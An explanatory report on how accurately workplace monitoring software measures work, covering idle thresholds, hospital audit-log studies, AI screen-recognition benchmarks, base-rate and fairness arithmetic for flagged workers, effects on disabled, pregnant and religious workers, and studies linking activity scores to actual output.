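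Magon and colleagues provide conversion factors for a wide range of thresholds so that researchers can compare results across studies. The best match varied fourfold between measures, so no single factor would work for all of them. A conversion that works on average for 242 doctors also won't correct the record of a doctor who reads slowly.

Other fields have also struggled to choose a threshold. *Prediction of trapezius muscle activity and shoulder, head, neck, and torso postures*, an ergonomics study, counted pauses of less than 30 seconds as part of computer work. Researchers who used keystroke logs to estimate how long students spent on programming assignments relied for years on ad hoc thresholds of between five minutes and an hour, according to *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*. Some of that difference is justified, because short pauses matter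 in a study of muscle strain but not in a study of homework. Employers measure time for a different purpose, so they can't adopt either field's thresholds.

### A strong correlation and a large undercount

The best evidence in favour of log data comes from a children's intensive care unit at Stanford. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's audit logs with screen recordings the hospital kept for technical support. One researcher watched the recordings and noted when each clinician logged in, became inactive and logged out. A second researcher independently checked a fifth of the recordings. The sample covered 31 doctors and other clinicians on 91 days in the summer of 2020.

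The logs closely matched the recordings on total time between log-in and log-out. The correlation was 0.98, and the two totals were within 15 minutes of each other on 83.5% of the days. But this measure doesn't use an idle threshold, so it includes any time when the clinician had left the desk without logging out.

Sinha and colleagues also calculated active time from the logs, using the excess-only rule with a threshold of one minute. The result was much lower than the active time in the recordings.

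| Median minutes per clinician per day | Audit log | Screen recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in, all days | 61 | 63 |
| Active, all days | 10 | 47 |
| Logged in, days with a scheduled shift | 136 | 129 |
| Active, days with a scheduled shift | 29.5 | 89 |

The correlation for active time was still 0.72, which Sinha and colleagues call strong. It can be strong despite the undercount because a correlation measures whether two figures rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Software that recorded exactly half of everyone's active time would correlate perfectly with an accurate record. A researcher could use it to compare busy weeks with quiet ones, but a worker whose pay depended on it would be paid for only half her active time.

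The undercount in the Stanford data is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the recordings are an imperfect standard. Sinha and colleagues counted clinicians as inactive only if they stayed inactive until the computer locked itself, which took 5 to 15 minutes, so someone who left for four minutes counted as active. They acknowledge that this may have overstated active time, so the true median could be well below 47 minutes. On at least a quarter of the days, the calculation from the logs produced no active time, even though it should credit up to a minute after every logged action. Missing log entries might be a better explanation than idle doctors.

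The recordings do give some idea of the opposite error. Clinicians were inactive for 24% of the time they were logged in, so an employer who relied on log-in time would overcount active use. But the 24% is not an estimate of time spent not working, because a doctor who stops using the computer may be getting coffee or attending to a sick child.

The 0.98 correlation therefore validates the logs as a measure of time in one program, not of time worked. On days with a scheduled shift, the logs recorded a median of 136 minutes between log-in and log-out, less than a fifth of even the shortest shift in the unit, where shifts last 12 to 24 hours. The logs didn't cover the phone and tablet versions of the record, and the recordings didn't show what clinicians did in other programs, such as searching the internet or reading a saved article. Neither source could distinguish patient care from administrative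 work or research done in the record. The office equivalent would be to confirm that software accurately measures time in Microsoft Word, then use it to judge someone who spends most of the day on the phone.

Within those limits, logs can be very accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with an observer's timings for 101 clinic visits. For steps such as checking in a patient or logging in to the electronic health record, the average difference was a minute or less. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, a review, describes a study of 79 hospital nurses in Pittsburgh whose observed use of the record agreed with Cerner's time stamps, though the nurses' own estimates of the time they spent on it did not. Logs are more reliable for establishing when someone did something on the computer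 than for inferring what happened between two such actions.

### How much of a shift happens away from the computer

A large part of a job can go unrecorded, as it does in emergency departments. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), an observer followed 20 emergency doctors in Los Angeles for one shift each in 2019. The observer recorded each change of activity on a tablet, for a total of 150 hours.

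The doctors spent a median of 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients. Talking to staff took another 15.9%, and telephone calls took 9.5%. Personal time, including meals, toilet breaks and looking at their own phones, came to 3.9%.

So the workers spent about two-thirds of the shift away from the computer, and only about one-sixteenth of that time was personal. A hospital that treated computer use as the only sign of work would wrongly count roughly 62% of the shift as idle. That figure assumes the software recognises all time at the computer as active, which the Stanford results give little reason to expect.

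An idle threshold would change the figure, but it couldn't separate work from rest. No doctor stayed away from the computer for much more than twenty minutes at a time. BrowseReporter's default threshold of twenty minutes would therefore count nearly all the bedside work and nearly all the breaks as active. Insightful's default of two minutes would wrongly flag many visits to patients as idle.

The study covers only daytime shifts at one hospital. The observer waited outside patients' rooms and assumed that all the time inside was spent on patient care. Observation stopped once a doctor had finished with patients and had only computer work left, so the computer's share of the full working day is higher than 34.1%. Even allowing for these limits, the share of work done away from the computer would be well above zero.

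Monitoring limited to the scheduled shift would also miss work done afterwards, when the doctors spent a median of 1.3 more hours in the record. Henreid and colleagues calculated this from audit logs with the same one-minute threshold that produced such low figures at Stanford, so the real amount may be higher.

Even a measure designed to capture such work can distort it. Epic's figure for time outside scheduled hours leaves out the half hour before a doctor's first appointment and the half hour after the last. Arndt and colleagues give the example of two doctors with the same number of clinic hours and the same total time in the record, one of whom sees patients five days a week and the other three. The rule excludes up to five hours a week for the first doctor and three for the second, so the second can appear to work two more hours outside clinic solely because of the timetable.

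### What models can recognise on the screen

Models that read the screen could reduce some of these errors, particularly those caused by crude labels for programs and websites. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models are good at identifying which task is on screen but much less reliable at judging what the person is doing about it.

*Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, published in October 2025, tested a model on 86 minutes of real recordings from clinicians' screens. The model assigned time to broad tasks with 94% accuracy and detected 90.6% of switches between tasks. It measured active time less accurately in tasks with subtle interactions, such as writing notes, than in tasks with clear visual changes, such as reviewing results. Lowering the inactivity threshold improved the results, but the researchers discovered this after the main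 test using the same recordings, so it needs to be checked on new ones.

Results for spreadsheet work are similar. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) used a model that interprets images to list the actions in a screen recording, so that it could recommend better ways of working. The model achieved an average F1 score of 90.5%, a measure that combines the share of listed actions that really happened with the share of real actions that were listed. It reliably detected insertions and deletions. Most of its errors involved quick actions that fell between two sampled frames, or small changes such as an edit to a formula in a neighbouring cell, though correcting one formula may be the most valuable thing an accountant does all morning.

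People also switch between tasks, which makes it harder to work out what any one action was for. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (August 2026) presented a system that uses screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions to separate tasks a person does in parallel. Its groupings agreed almost perfectly with the correct ones (0.974). It reconstructed only 74.9% of the steps, though this was far more than the best earlier method managed. The test used controlled recordings of people and AI agents, and an ordinary working day would probably be messier.

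Judging a person's state is much harder. *GUIDE* (March 2026), a benchmark, tested whether models could watch video of someone using a program and choose which of nine states the person was in, such as exploring, debugging or being frustrated. No model exceeded 45% accuracy and most were below 40%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The best were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The most common error was mistaking frustration or debugging for ordinary progress or exploration. A monitoring tool with this weakness might report that a worker was making normal progress, rather than idle, when she had been stuck for an hour and needed help.

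*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) reports the test closest to an employer's question. It describes an assistant for people who want to avoid distractions. The user states what she intends to do, and a model compares her screenshots with that intention. It gives each screenshot a distraction score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more means off-task. With user feedback but no clarifying questions, the assistant was right 84.5% of the time on a benchmark of artificially mixed sessions. Adding clarifying questions at the start raised accuracy to 87.8%. On records from real use, accuracy was 89.9%.

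That is impressive for software given only a screenshot and a sentence or two of explanation. But it is still wrong about once in every eight to ten judgements, even when the user has told it her plans and wants it to succeed. An employer's tool may have only a general description of the job, as in Citrix's system, and a worker who fears the result has less reason to help it. Overall accuracy also combines false positives with false negatives, so it can't be used to work out what share of the flagged screenshots showed someone working. That share depends partly on how often people were distracted.

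## How likely is a flagged worker to have been working, and who is misjudged most?

When few workers are idle, most of the people whom monitoring software flags may have been working, even if the software is seldom wrong. So many people are working that the small share flagged by mistake can outnumber the idle people flagged correctly.

In a hypothetical company of 1,000 workers, 50 are seriously idle. The software correctly flags 80% of the idle workers, or 40 people. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 people. Of the 135 workers flagged, only 40, about 30%, are seriously idle.

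The software flags 10% of the people who were working, which is its false-positive rate, but 70% of the people it flags were working. A manager who confuses these two figures will think that a flagged worker was almost certainly idle, when she was probably working. The vendor could advertise the software as nearly 90% accurate, since it classifies 895 of the 1,000 workers correctly.

The flags are still informative. A worker picked at random has a 5% chance of being idle, compared with 30% for a flagged worker and about 1% for a worker without a flag. An employer could reasonably use the flags to decide whom to talk to first, but a 30% chance that someone was idle is a poor reason to dock their pay.

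The result depends heavily on how common idling is. The table keeps the same software and changes only the number of idle workers.

| Share of the 1,000 workers who are idle | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

About 11% of the workers would have to be idle for half the flags to be right. If 5% are idle, the false-positive rate has to fall below half a percent for nine in ten flags to be right.

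The true share of idle workers, called the base rate, depends on what the employer means by idle. Fortune (2016) describes a study by the economists Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh of how Americans spend their time at work. Those who reported any time not working averaged just over 50 minutes of it a day, and a tiny fraction reported doing no work at all. About half of the non-working time went on eating. Software that flags anyone with half an hour of non-work would therefore often be right, but much of the time it detected would be meal breaks. If the employer wants to find people who do almost nothing, the base rate is probably very low and most flags will be wrong.

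### A department that reads more

Another department of the same company has 400 people, whose work involves more reading and telephone calls. Twenty of them (again 5%) are seriously idle, and the software again catches 80% of those, or 16 people. But long pauses for reading raise the false-positive rate to 25%, so the software also flags 95 of the 380 who are working. Only 16 of the 111 flags, or 14%, are correct.

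The software has now flagged 28% of the readers and 13.5% of the other staff. A manager who compared the two departments would conclude that the readers were twice as idle, although both groups are actually idle at the same rate. She might then watch the readers more closely and find more flags, which would seem to confirm her suspicion.

### Why ranking always finds someone

Some employers flag the lowest-scoring workers instead of setting a fixed limit. If a company has 1,000 workers, 50 of them idle, and flags the bottom 10% every month, it will flag 100 people. At least half of those flags will be wrong, however accurate the ranking. If all 50 idle workers then started working properly, the company would still flag 100 people the next month, all of them wrongly.

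Comparing each worker with the average has a similar effect, because someone is below average unless all the scores are identical. In a hard-working team, the bottom worker may be only a minute or two a day behind the next one up. If the company ranked the readers with everyone else, the readers would cluster at the bottom because of their pauses.

Fixed benchmarks can have the same fault when an employer derives them from other workers' scores. Seven of the eleven organisations GAO interviewed said a benchmark might not represent the whole workforce. Two researchers told GAO that the sample behind it might contain too few disabled, older or female workers. Someone who works steadily but differently from the people in the sample could then be unable to meet the target.

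### What averaging removes

Averaging over several weeks corrects some errors well. Guidance for managers at Amazon (2023), which the British campaign group Foxglove published, set a final written warning for 60 to 119 minutes off task in a single day and dismissal for two hours or more. In 2021, probably after the guidance was written, Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, told American staff that the company would start averaging time off task over a longer period, to get "more signal and less noise".

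Clark listed some sources of noise, including mechanical failures and conversations with a manager. A broken conveyor belt can ruin anyone's figures for a day, but it is unlikely to affect the same person every day for a month. Errors that come from the job or from a person's way of working recur every day, so averaging does not remove them.

Suppose a clerk and a reader both work all day, and their employer flags anyone with more than 45 recorded idle minutes a day. The software wrongly records an average of 35 idle minutes a day for the clerk and 55 for the reader. Both figures vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, so about two-thirds of days fall within 15 minutes of the average. On any given day, the clerk has about a 25% chance of being flagged and the reader about 75%.

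If the employer averages 20 days, the random variation shrinks by a factor of the square root of 20, to about 3.4 minutes. Assuming that the daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the clerk's chance of a flag drops to well under 1%, while the reader's rises to more than 99%. The reader's flag would still be wrong, but the evidence against her would look stronger because it rests on a month of data.

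Waiting for a second flag has the same limitation. Suppose the manager in the company of 1,000 acts only on workers whom the software flags two months in a row. If the errors are random, about 10 of the 95 wrongly flagged workers will get a second flag, along with 32 of the 40 idle ones, so 77% of the repeat flags will be right. But if the 95 are people whose duties always involve long pauses, all of them will get a second flag, and only 25% of the repeat flags will be right, slightly worse than after one month.

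### Three meanings of fairness

Treating the two departments fairly could mean different things. The employer could apply the same idle threshold to everyone. It could ensure that people who are working face the same risk of being wrongly flagged in both departments (equal false-positive rates). Or it could make flags equally reliable, so that a flagged reader is as likely to have been idle as a flagged worker in the other department.

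The hypothetical company applies the same threshold to everyone, but the results are unequal in the other two senses. The false-positive rates are 10% and 25%, and the shares of flags that are correct are 30% and 14%.

A longer threshold for the readers could correct this. If it lowered their false-positive rate to 10%, the software would wrongly flag 38 of them instead of 95. If it still caught 16 idle readers, 30% of their flags would be right, the same as in the rest of the company. In practice, a longer threshold would probably miss more real idling. If it caught only 12 idle readers, 24% of their flags would be right, so the readers would have the same false-positive rate as the rest of the company but a slightly lower share of correct flags. A longer threshold would still be fairer to the readers than the one used for everyone else.

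When groups really do idle at different rates, no choice of threshold gives an acceptable solution. Suppose that 40 of the 400 readers are idle instead of 20, twice the rate among other staff. If the software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it produces 32 correct flags and 36 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is then the same for both groups, but 47% of the flags on readers are correct, compared with 30% for other staff. Two changes could make the flags equally reliable, but neither would help anyone who is working. The employer could wrongly flag 76 readers instead of 36, raising their false-positive rate to 21%, or it could keep that rate at 10% and deliberately catch only 15 of the 40 idle readers.

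The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict is general. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, one identity ties the quantities together for any method of sorting people into two classes:

False-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) ÷ r] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that is idle, r is the share of flags that are right, and m is the share of idle workers the software misses. For the 1,000 workers, p is 0.05, r is 40 ÷ 135 and m is 0.2, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.10. If two groups have different values of p but the same r and m, their false-positive rates must differ.

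The same book tests this on a simulated population of 20,000 people in two equal groups, with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that is equally reliable for both. At every common threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives among its innocent members and fewer missed cases. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives this conflict between equal reliability and equal error rates from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that a score cannot otherwise achieve both kinds of equality.

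*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by requiring the underlying scores to be equally reliable and the yes-or-no decisions based on them to have equal error rates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies both requirements to a single output. The approach could suit an employer whose software produces a graded score, but not one whose software produces only a flag.

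Philosophers disagree about which kind of equality fairness requires. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and stresses that they conflict with reliable scores whenever base rates differ. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines whether fairness requires calibration, which means that a given score has the same meaning in every group. The first argument does little to defend an employer whose software wrongly flags workers who are reading. In the original example, these workers have a higher false-positive rate because the software mistakes reading for idleness, even though base rates are equal. The same mistake also makes their flags less reliable.

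The right measure also depends on what happens after a worker is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a test only triggers a second look, but that equal false-positive rates matter more when the outcome is detention. By the same reasoning, an employer that only asks flagged workers what they were doing might care most about how likely each flag is to be correct. An employer that cuts their pay should care more about false positives, because each one deprives a worker of wages she has earned.

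To check any of these measures, however, the employer has to establish who was really working.

### Evidence on particular groups

No published study appears to have measured how often monitoring software wrongly flags disabled workers, pregnant workers or people who pray during shifts, compared with their colleagues. None of the 122 studies in GAO's review explicitly addressed how digital surveillance affects disabled workers' employment opportunities, and GAO found none on workers with accents.

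The kind of evidence therefore varies by group. A measured difference comes from data comparing groups or types of work. A documented case is a specific account of what happened to someone, which may be disputed. A plausible mechanism follows from how the software works, but nobody has shown how often it does harm.

#### Disabled and chronically ill workers

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, has written about disabled workers in the most detail. Its early report, *Bossware May Be Hazardous To Your Health* (Scherer, 2021), concentrated on health and safety. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (2022) describes how automated rules can punish people who need more rest, have urgent bathroom needs or take longer to process information. These mechanisms are plausible, but the Center gives no error rates. In a newsletter,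 it objects that such systems hold all employees to one standard of behaviour, whereas a human manager may be better able to allow for individual needs.

Some of these errors involve rest rather than reading. The software correctly records that a resting worker isn't working, but the employer mistakenly treats a permitted or medically necessary break as a sign of idleness. Even a sensor that can detect reading can't determine which breaks a worker is entitled to.

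The most detailed cases come from the New Jersey Attorney General's lawsuit against Amazon, *Platkin v. Amazon* (2025). The state describes an employee whose job was to count packages in bins. Amazon had excused him from lifting or bending, so he couldn't count bins above his head or below his waist. His count rate fell, and Amazon wrote him up for it. According to the state, an internal investigation later confirmed that the write-ups resulted directly from his disability, and Amazon recommended removing them.

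In another case, an employee with a herniated disc had permission to avoid heavy items, but his site kept assigning him to an area where he had to pack them. His supervisor then wrote him up for low productivity. The count of items he packed may well have been accurate, but it was poor evidence of whether he was working.

These cases are documented, but they are allegations. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Claims Amazon Discriminated Against Pregnant, Disabled Workers* (2025) notes that Amazon has denied having production quotas. The lawsuit was still in progress in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

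New Jersey also alleges a wider pattern in which an automated system issues productivity-related discipline without checking why a worker fell short. One researcher told GAO that employers disproportionately discipline disabled workers when they use digital surveillance, but GAO found no adequate study measuring this difference.

The National Disability Institute and New Disabled South spent a year studying disabled workers and workplace technology through 30 interviews, nine focus groups and a national survey. Such research can uncover problems employers have missed, but it doesn't measure false-positive rates.

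#### Users of dictation and other assistive technology

Someone who dictates a report for an hour may produce several pages with hardly a key press or click. If the monitoring software recognises only physical input, it will treat most of that hour as idle. It might count the hour as active if the dictation program enters text as simulated key presses. Dictation users could therefore plausibly be misjudged, and the size of the error will depend on which monitoring and dictation products are used together. An employer could test this by having someone dictate for an hour with the monitoring software running.

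Software can also record a worker as active while she rests. If she steers the pointer with her head or eyes, she may move it almost constantly, and a product that counts any mouse movement would record that as activity.

The evidence is better for blind and low-vision workers, though it concerns their output rather than idle time. *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025) draws on interviews with such workers in the technology industry. Some had to relearn screen-reader commands when they changed employers. Another couldn't use the automated features of his company's calling software, so he had to record every voicemail by hand, which he felt worsened misperceptions of his productivity. A productivity score would count the time he lost to the inaccessible software against him.

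#### Neurodivergent workers

Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, may need pauses between tasks or may look away from the screen to concentrate. An idle timer could plausibly count the pauses as unproductive time, and a webcam check could do the same when they look away.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also documents the case of "Alma", a disabled and neurodivergent university adviser who needed breaks between meetings. A supervisor with administrator access to Alma's calendar and online activity noticed the breaks and began to micromanage Alma's schedule and tasks. The employer also judged advisers by how many students they met, so the adviser designed surveys to show that Alma held fewer meetings but gave each student more attention.

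This is Alma's own account, and the supervisor, not an algorithm, drew the conclusion. But it illustrates two independent problems. The activity record exposed breaks that Alma needed, and the count of meetings did not measure the quality of the advice.

#### Pregnant workers

Pregnant workers may need more frequent bathroom breaks, time sitting down and a slower pace, all of which lengthen the gaps between scans. Warehouse software could plausibly flag them wrongly as a result. New Jersey alleges that Amazon's automated discipline disproportionately penalises pregnant workers.

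In a separate case, four former warehouse employees sued Amazon in September 2026, accusing it of penalising some workers for taking breaks to pump milk or time off for hospital visits (Savage, 2026, *Lawsuit*). One of them, Jennifer Hatch, had a high-risk pregnancy and asked to sit for 15 minutes every four hours. She says Amazon delayed and then denied her requests. It later dismissed her under its attendance policy, after she repeatedly clocked out early to go to hospital.

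Amazon disputes these accounts and says it approved more than 99.9% of pregnancy-related accommodations over the past year. Hatch was dismissed over attendance, not idle time, so her documented allegation that her employer treated medically necessary absence as misconduct is only indirect evidence about idle-time software.

#### Workers who pray during shifts

Amazon confirmed that it paid for prayer breaks of less than 20 minutes but did not adjust productivity expectations for them, according to CBS News' *Muslim Amazon employees say they fear taking time to pray at work*. It said it would adjust expectations for longer, unpaid breaks. LaborPress reported on a Minnesota warehouse where at least 30% of the more than 1,500 workers came from East Africa, most of them Muslims. One worker with a quota of 240 boxes an hour said that breaks slowed her rate and put her at risk of dismissal, so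 she and her colleagues usually chose prayer over going to the bathroom.

The effect of a short break depends on the period over which the employer measures a worker's rate. A worker who prays for ten minutes has fifty minutes left to pack the hour's 240 boxes, so she would have to pack 20% faster, at 288 an hour. If Amazon averaged her rate over ten hours of packing with two such breaks, she would need to pack about 248 an hour, or 3% faster. That is a small disadvantage for most workers, but it could matter to someone who only just meets the quota.

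Three Somali women at the warehouse filed discrimination charges in May 2019, according to Muslim Advocates' *Muslim Workers File Religious Discrimination Charges Against Amazon* (2019). MPR News' *3 Minnesota Muslim workers file discrimination complaint against Amazon* (2019) reports that pressure to meet quotas made them worry about taking breaks to pray. Amazon's rule and the women's complaint are documented, but they don't show how many people received a warning because they had prayed. The rule may also have changed since 2019.

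#### People whose duties are partly offline

Researchers have directly measured the underlying problem only in this group, as they did with the emergency doctors in Los Angeles. But they measured a difference in how people work, not in how often real software flags them.

Offline duties may also lead the software to misjudge women more often than men. One researcher told GAO that women often contribute through relationship-building and collaboration, which digital tools can't measure. If women in an office do more of the mentoring, they could plausibly score lower even though the software treats every pause in input identically. GAO counted five studies that found negative effects of digital surveillance on women's employment opportunities, but the example it describes concerns software that reads emotions, not software that tracks idle time.

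The evidence on older workers is similarly mixed. A researcher told GAO that some older workers who need frequent breaks for their health may skip them to avoid being flagged. The software would then record no false positive, but skipping the breaks would harm their health.

### Unequal exposure to monitoring

A group can receive more wrong flags because employers monitor it more, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Surveys have measured how much monitoring differs between groups, though they rely on what workers report.

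*Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress* reports the largest difference by disability, from an online poll of 2,209 workers in England and Wales in December 2021. In the poll, 39% of people with a severe disability or condition said their employer monitored all their activities, compared with 21% of people with no disability. The figure was 33% for Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers and 19% for white workers. The TUC, Britain's main union federation, campaigns for tighter rules on monitoring, and the severely disabled group was probably small, so the exact size of the disability gap is uncertain.

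The racial gap in electronic monitoring that Hertel-Fernandez found in a survey of American workers extends to automatic scheduling, which 52% of Black workers, 46% of Hispanic workers and 30% of white workers reported. Monitoring varied little with education or earnings.

Mac, Yelin and colleagues, in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, found smaller racial differences but larger ones by education. They used a survey of 4,014 Californians from 2022 and 2023. Among those who had worked recently, 38% said their employer keeps track of how quickly they work. The share was 42% for Hispanic workers and 33% for white workers. People with no more than a high-school education were about twice as likely to say so as those with graduate degrees. The question didn't mention software, so some of them may have been describing tracking by a supervisor.

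In California, speed tracking varied more by type of employment than by race. Among people who find work through apps, 59% reported that their speed was tracked, as did 57% of those who can't keep their current job as long as they wish, compared with 27% of people with a single permanent, full-time daytime job. Employers therefore seem to track speed most often among workers who may find it hardest to challenge a mistake. In-person workers reported such tracking more often than remote workers (43% versus 32%).

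Older workers may be less likely to be monitored than younger ones but more likely to be misjudged when they are. Californians aged 18 to 24 were more than two and a half times as likely to report speed monitoring as workers over 65, but GAO's interviewees worried that unsuitable benchmarks would put older workers at a disadvantage.

British research found a different pattern for age. Workers under 30 and over 60 are more likely to hold jobs with a high risk of intrusive monitoring, as are Black workers, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) of work by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. These findings are based on the kinds of job people hold, such as those with little autonomy, so they indicate the risk of monitoring rather than how much takes place.

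If employers monitor a larger share of one group, that group can receive more wrong flags even when the software treats everyone alike. Suppose that the software flags 10% of the monitored people who are working, whether or not they are disabled, and that 5% of each group is idle. Based on the TUC's figures, employers would monitor 390 of every 1,000 severely disabled workers and wrongly flag about 37. They would monitor 210 of every 1,000 workers with no disability and wrongly flag about 20. An audit would find the same false-positive rate for both groups, even though severely disabled workers received nearly twice as many wrong flags.

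## Does a higher score mean more work done, and does scoring people raise output?

To test whether workers with higher productivity scores finish more work, researchers need records of activity and output for the same people, and few employers have both.

### Longer hours without more output

HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT services company, does have both. Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022), in *Work from Home & Productivity*, analysed its records on 10,384 employees from April 2019 to August 2020. The company switched to working from home in March 2020, so the paper could compare the same people in the office and at home.

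HCL's monitoring software recorded time as work when the employee was using the keyboard or mouse in a program on a list of relevant tools. It also counted time in calendar meetings, including face-to-face ones. Someone who spent eight hours at her desk might get credit for only five.

The company measured output separately. Each supervisor chose a measure of the most important part of the employee's job, such as the number of code segments completed, and set a monthly goal for it. Code counted only if it met standards for errors, speed and functionality. An output of 100 meant the employee had met the goal exactly.

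Before they switched to working from home, employees averaged 5.1 recorded hours per working day. The switch added 1.6 to 2.1 hours, depending on how the analysis allows for earlier trends. Output stayed about the same or fell by half a percentage point. A manager who looked only at recorded hours would have seen a rise of 31–42% and might have thought staff were getting far more done.

Gibbs and colleagues estimate that output per hour fell by 8–19%, though a version of their analysis that uses logarithms implies a fall of 25–28%. They think that people kept working until they met the same goals, but needed longer because meetings and calls broke up the day. Among 914 employees with more detailed records, more time in uninterrupted blocks of two hours or more was associated with higher productivity, while time in meetings and work outside office hours did little to predict it. Software that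 adds up active minutes counts an uninterrupted hour the same as an hour split into six pieces.

Employees with children at home increased their recorded time by about 0.3 hours a day more than their colleagues did, but there was no significant difference in output. In a ranking by active time, these parents would have moved up because they took longer to do the same work.

The extra hours may have other explanations. Employees might have faked activity, but Gibbs and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because hours also rose on a second measure that the staff didn't know about. The software might also have missed chats in the corridor but counted the online calls that later replaced them. Gibbs and colleagues believe this explains at most a small part of the increase.

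A bigger limitation is that the output figure hardly varies. At least half of the monthly figures were exactly 100, because people tended to stop when they reached the goal. The study is therefore good evidence that recorded hours can rise by a third without more output, but a weak test of whether the worker with the most recorded hours could also produce the most.

The supervisors' ratings are harder to interpret. Ratings were about a tenth of a point better on a five-point scale for each extra hour recorded per day, while average output had no statistically significant effect once the analysis controlled for hours and productivity. Together, hours, output and productivity explained only 4–6% of the variation in ratings. Gibbs and colleagues take the link between hours and ratings as a sign that the hours are meaningful, but HCL's managers used the software's reports to supervise and evaluate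 people, so their ratings may partly reflect those reports. An employer who checks a productivity score against managers' ratings should use managers who haven't seen the score.

### How well activity predicts performance

In *Mind the Gap*, Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) asked software developers at Microsoft to rate their own productivity each day from one to five stars, and recorded how long they spent in each type of program. Time spent coding explained 7% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the time spent in every other type of program raised this to 9%.

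That 7% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. If two of the rated days were picked at random, the day with more coding would have the better rating a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that both figures follow a bell curve.

Part of the weakness comes from the ratings, because one developer gives an ordinary day three stars and another gives it four. Allowing for each person's usual rating raised the explained variation to 34%. Adding the developers' own descriptions of the day, such as whether they had slept badly or had many interruptions, raised it to 47%. Travelling lowered a day's rating by nearly a full star. Monitoring software wouldn't normally record a bad night's sleep, and it could easily log travel as idle time.

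Only 81 of the 1,066 developers invited took part, and people can misjudge their own productivity. A busy day of small tasks may feel more productive than a day spent finding one serious fault. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes an application that collects both activity data and workers' own reports, and reasonably concludes that neither should replace the other.

Some researchers track more than computer use. Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being*, gave office workers a fitness tracker, a phone app and four small radio beacons, which could detect how long they spent at their desks and how often they left for more than 5, 15 or 30 minutes. A model used these data and some social media posts to predict how the workers rated their own task performance. Its predictions had a rank correlation of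 about 0.30 with the ratings, so it put roughly 65% of pairs of workers in the right order. A model based on personality and cognitive ability did almost as well, at about 0.28.

A largely overlapping team, Mirjafari, Masaba and colleagues, got a more impressive result in *Differentiating Higher and Lower Job Performers in the Workplace Using Mobile Sensing* (2019) by sorting people into only two groups. Their model correctly distinguished a randomly chosen higher performer from a randomly chosen lower performer 83% of the time, or 65% with phone data alone. Many of the differences between the groups had little to do with what people did at work. Higher performers had steadier heart rates and unlocked their phones less in the evening, for example, so an employer who used such a model would be judging people partly by how they live at home.

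| Study | Workers | Data | What counted as performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and colleagues | 10,384 IT staff | Recorded working hours | Share of monthly goal completed | Hours up 1.6–2.1 a day, output flat or slightly down |
| Beller and colleagues | 81 developers, 1,479 daily ratings | Time in each type of program | Own daily rating | 9% of variation explained |
| Robles-Granda and colleagues | 757 office workers | Wristband, phone, beacons, social media | Own answers to questionnaires | Rank correlation of about 0.30 |
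| Mirjafari and colleagues | 554 office workers | Wristband, phone, beacons | Own answers to questionnaires | Higher performer identified in 83% of pairs |

*A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* (2022) describes another study, of 603 office workers over 110 days, in which daily activities explained a small part of task performance. Activity data may therefore be informative enough to study averages across hundreds of people, but they are far too weak to decide which of two colleagues is the better worker. Three of the four studies in the table also relied on workers' opinions of themselves, so they don't show how well activity predicts the amount or quality of finished work.

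### How AI tools loosen the link

Software developers now have tools that produce activity for them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and what they call sync agents write and edit code alongside her. Async agents work on a whole task without her. Developers who adopted all three made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

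| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. If AI doubles the code written but the reviewer reads no faster, much of the new code waits for review. According to Eastwood's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer expects AI to ease some of these bottlenecks too. The gap between code written and software released may therefore narrow.

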